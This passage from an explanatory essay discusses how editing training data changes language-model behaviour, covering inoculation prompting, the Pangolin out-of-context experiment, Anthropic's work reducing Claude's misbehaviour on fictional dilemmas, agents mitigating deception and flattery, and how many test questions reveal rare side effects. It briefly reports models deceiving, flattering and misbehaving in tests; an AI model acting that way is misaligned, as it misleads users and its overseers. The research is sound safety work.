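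Still, an expert can't tell from this test how far to trust a warning. Every dataset in the collection had a side effect, so the test didn't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm about harmless data. A model that always lists four plausible dangers would do well on the test but would frustrate users with false alarms in practice. A fairer test would include ordinary datasets with no known side effect and let the model answer "none".

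### Edits that worked as intended

Some deliberate edits have had the effect their designers wanted. One came out of the control experiment with insecure code. If developers have to train on answers that look bad out of context, they can leave those unchanged and rewrite the requests so that the user explicitly asks for such answers. Marks and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. Anyone who can write a clear sentence can do it, though Evans mentions that some misbehaviour can remain under certain conditions.

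Plain descriptions in the training data can also change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used related ideas to improve the behaviour of older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

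Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score too, but did not improve the results of separate audits. An expert who corrects a model one mistake at a time will naturally add a good answer to each question the model got wrong, and a test with similar questions will then make the edit look more successful than it is. Examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour may carry over better to other situations, and a teacher or nurse could write them.

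AI agents can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This supports editing data only to the extent that the winning methods changed the training examples, since an agent can also change the training procedure. Researchers also already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents had a score to improve, which they wouldn't have for a side effect that nobody had thought to test for.

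### Testing the model after an edit

Because prediction is unreliable, anyone who edits the data also has to test the resulting model, and finding rare side effects takes many questions. If a side effect appears in 5% of the relevant answers, a tester needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. She needs 149 if it appears in 2%, and 299 if it appears in 1%. She should also ask the original model the same questions, because it may sometimes misbehave in the same way.

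The questions have to cover more than the subject of the edit. The model that apologised too much did so when users criticised it, so even a thousand polite questions might not have revealed the problem. A domain expert can help by listing the situations her colleagues and clients would create, such as an angry patient, a confused one, or one who asks about something else. Training the model several times on the same data would also help, because a side effect may appear in only some of the runs.
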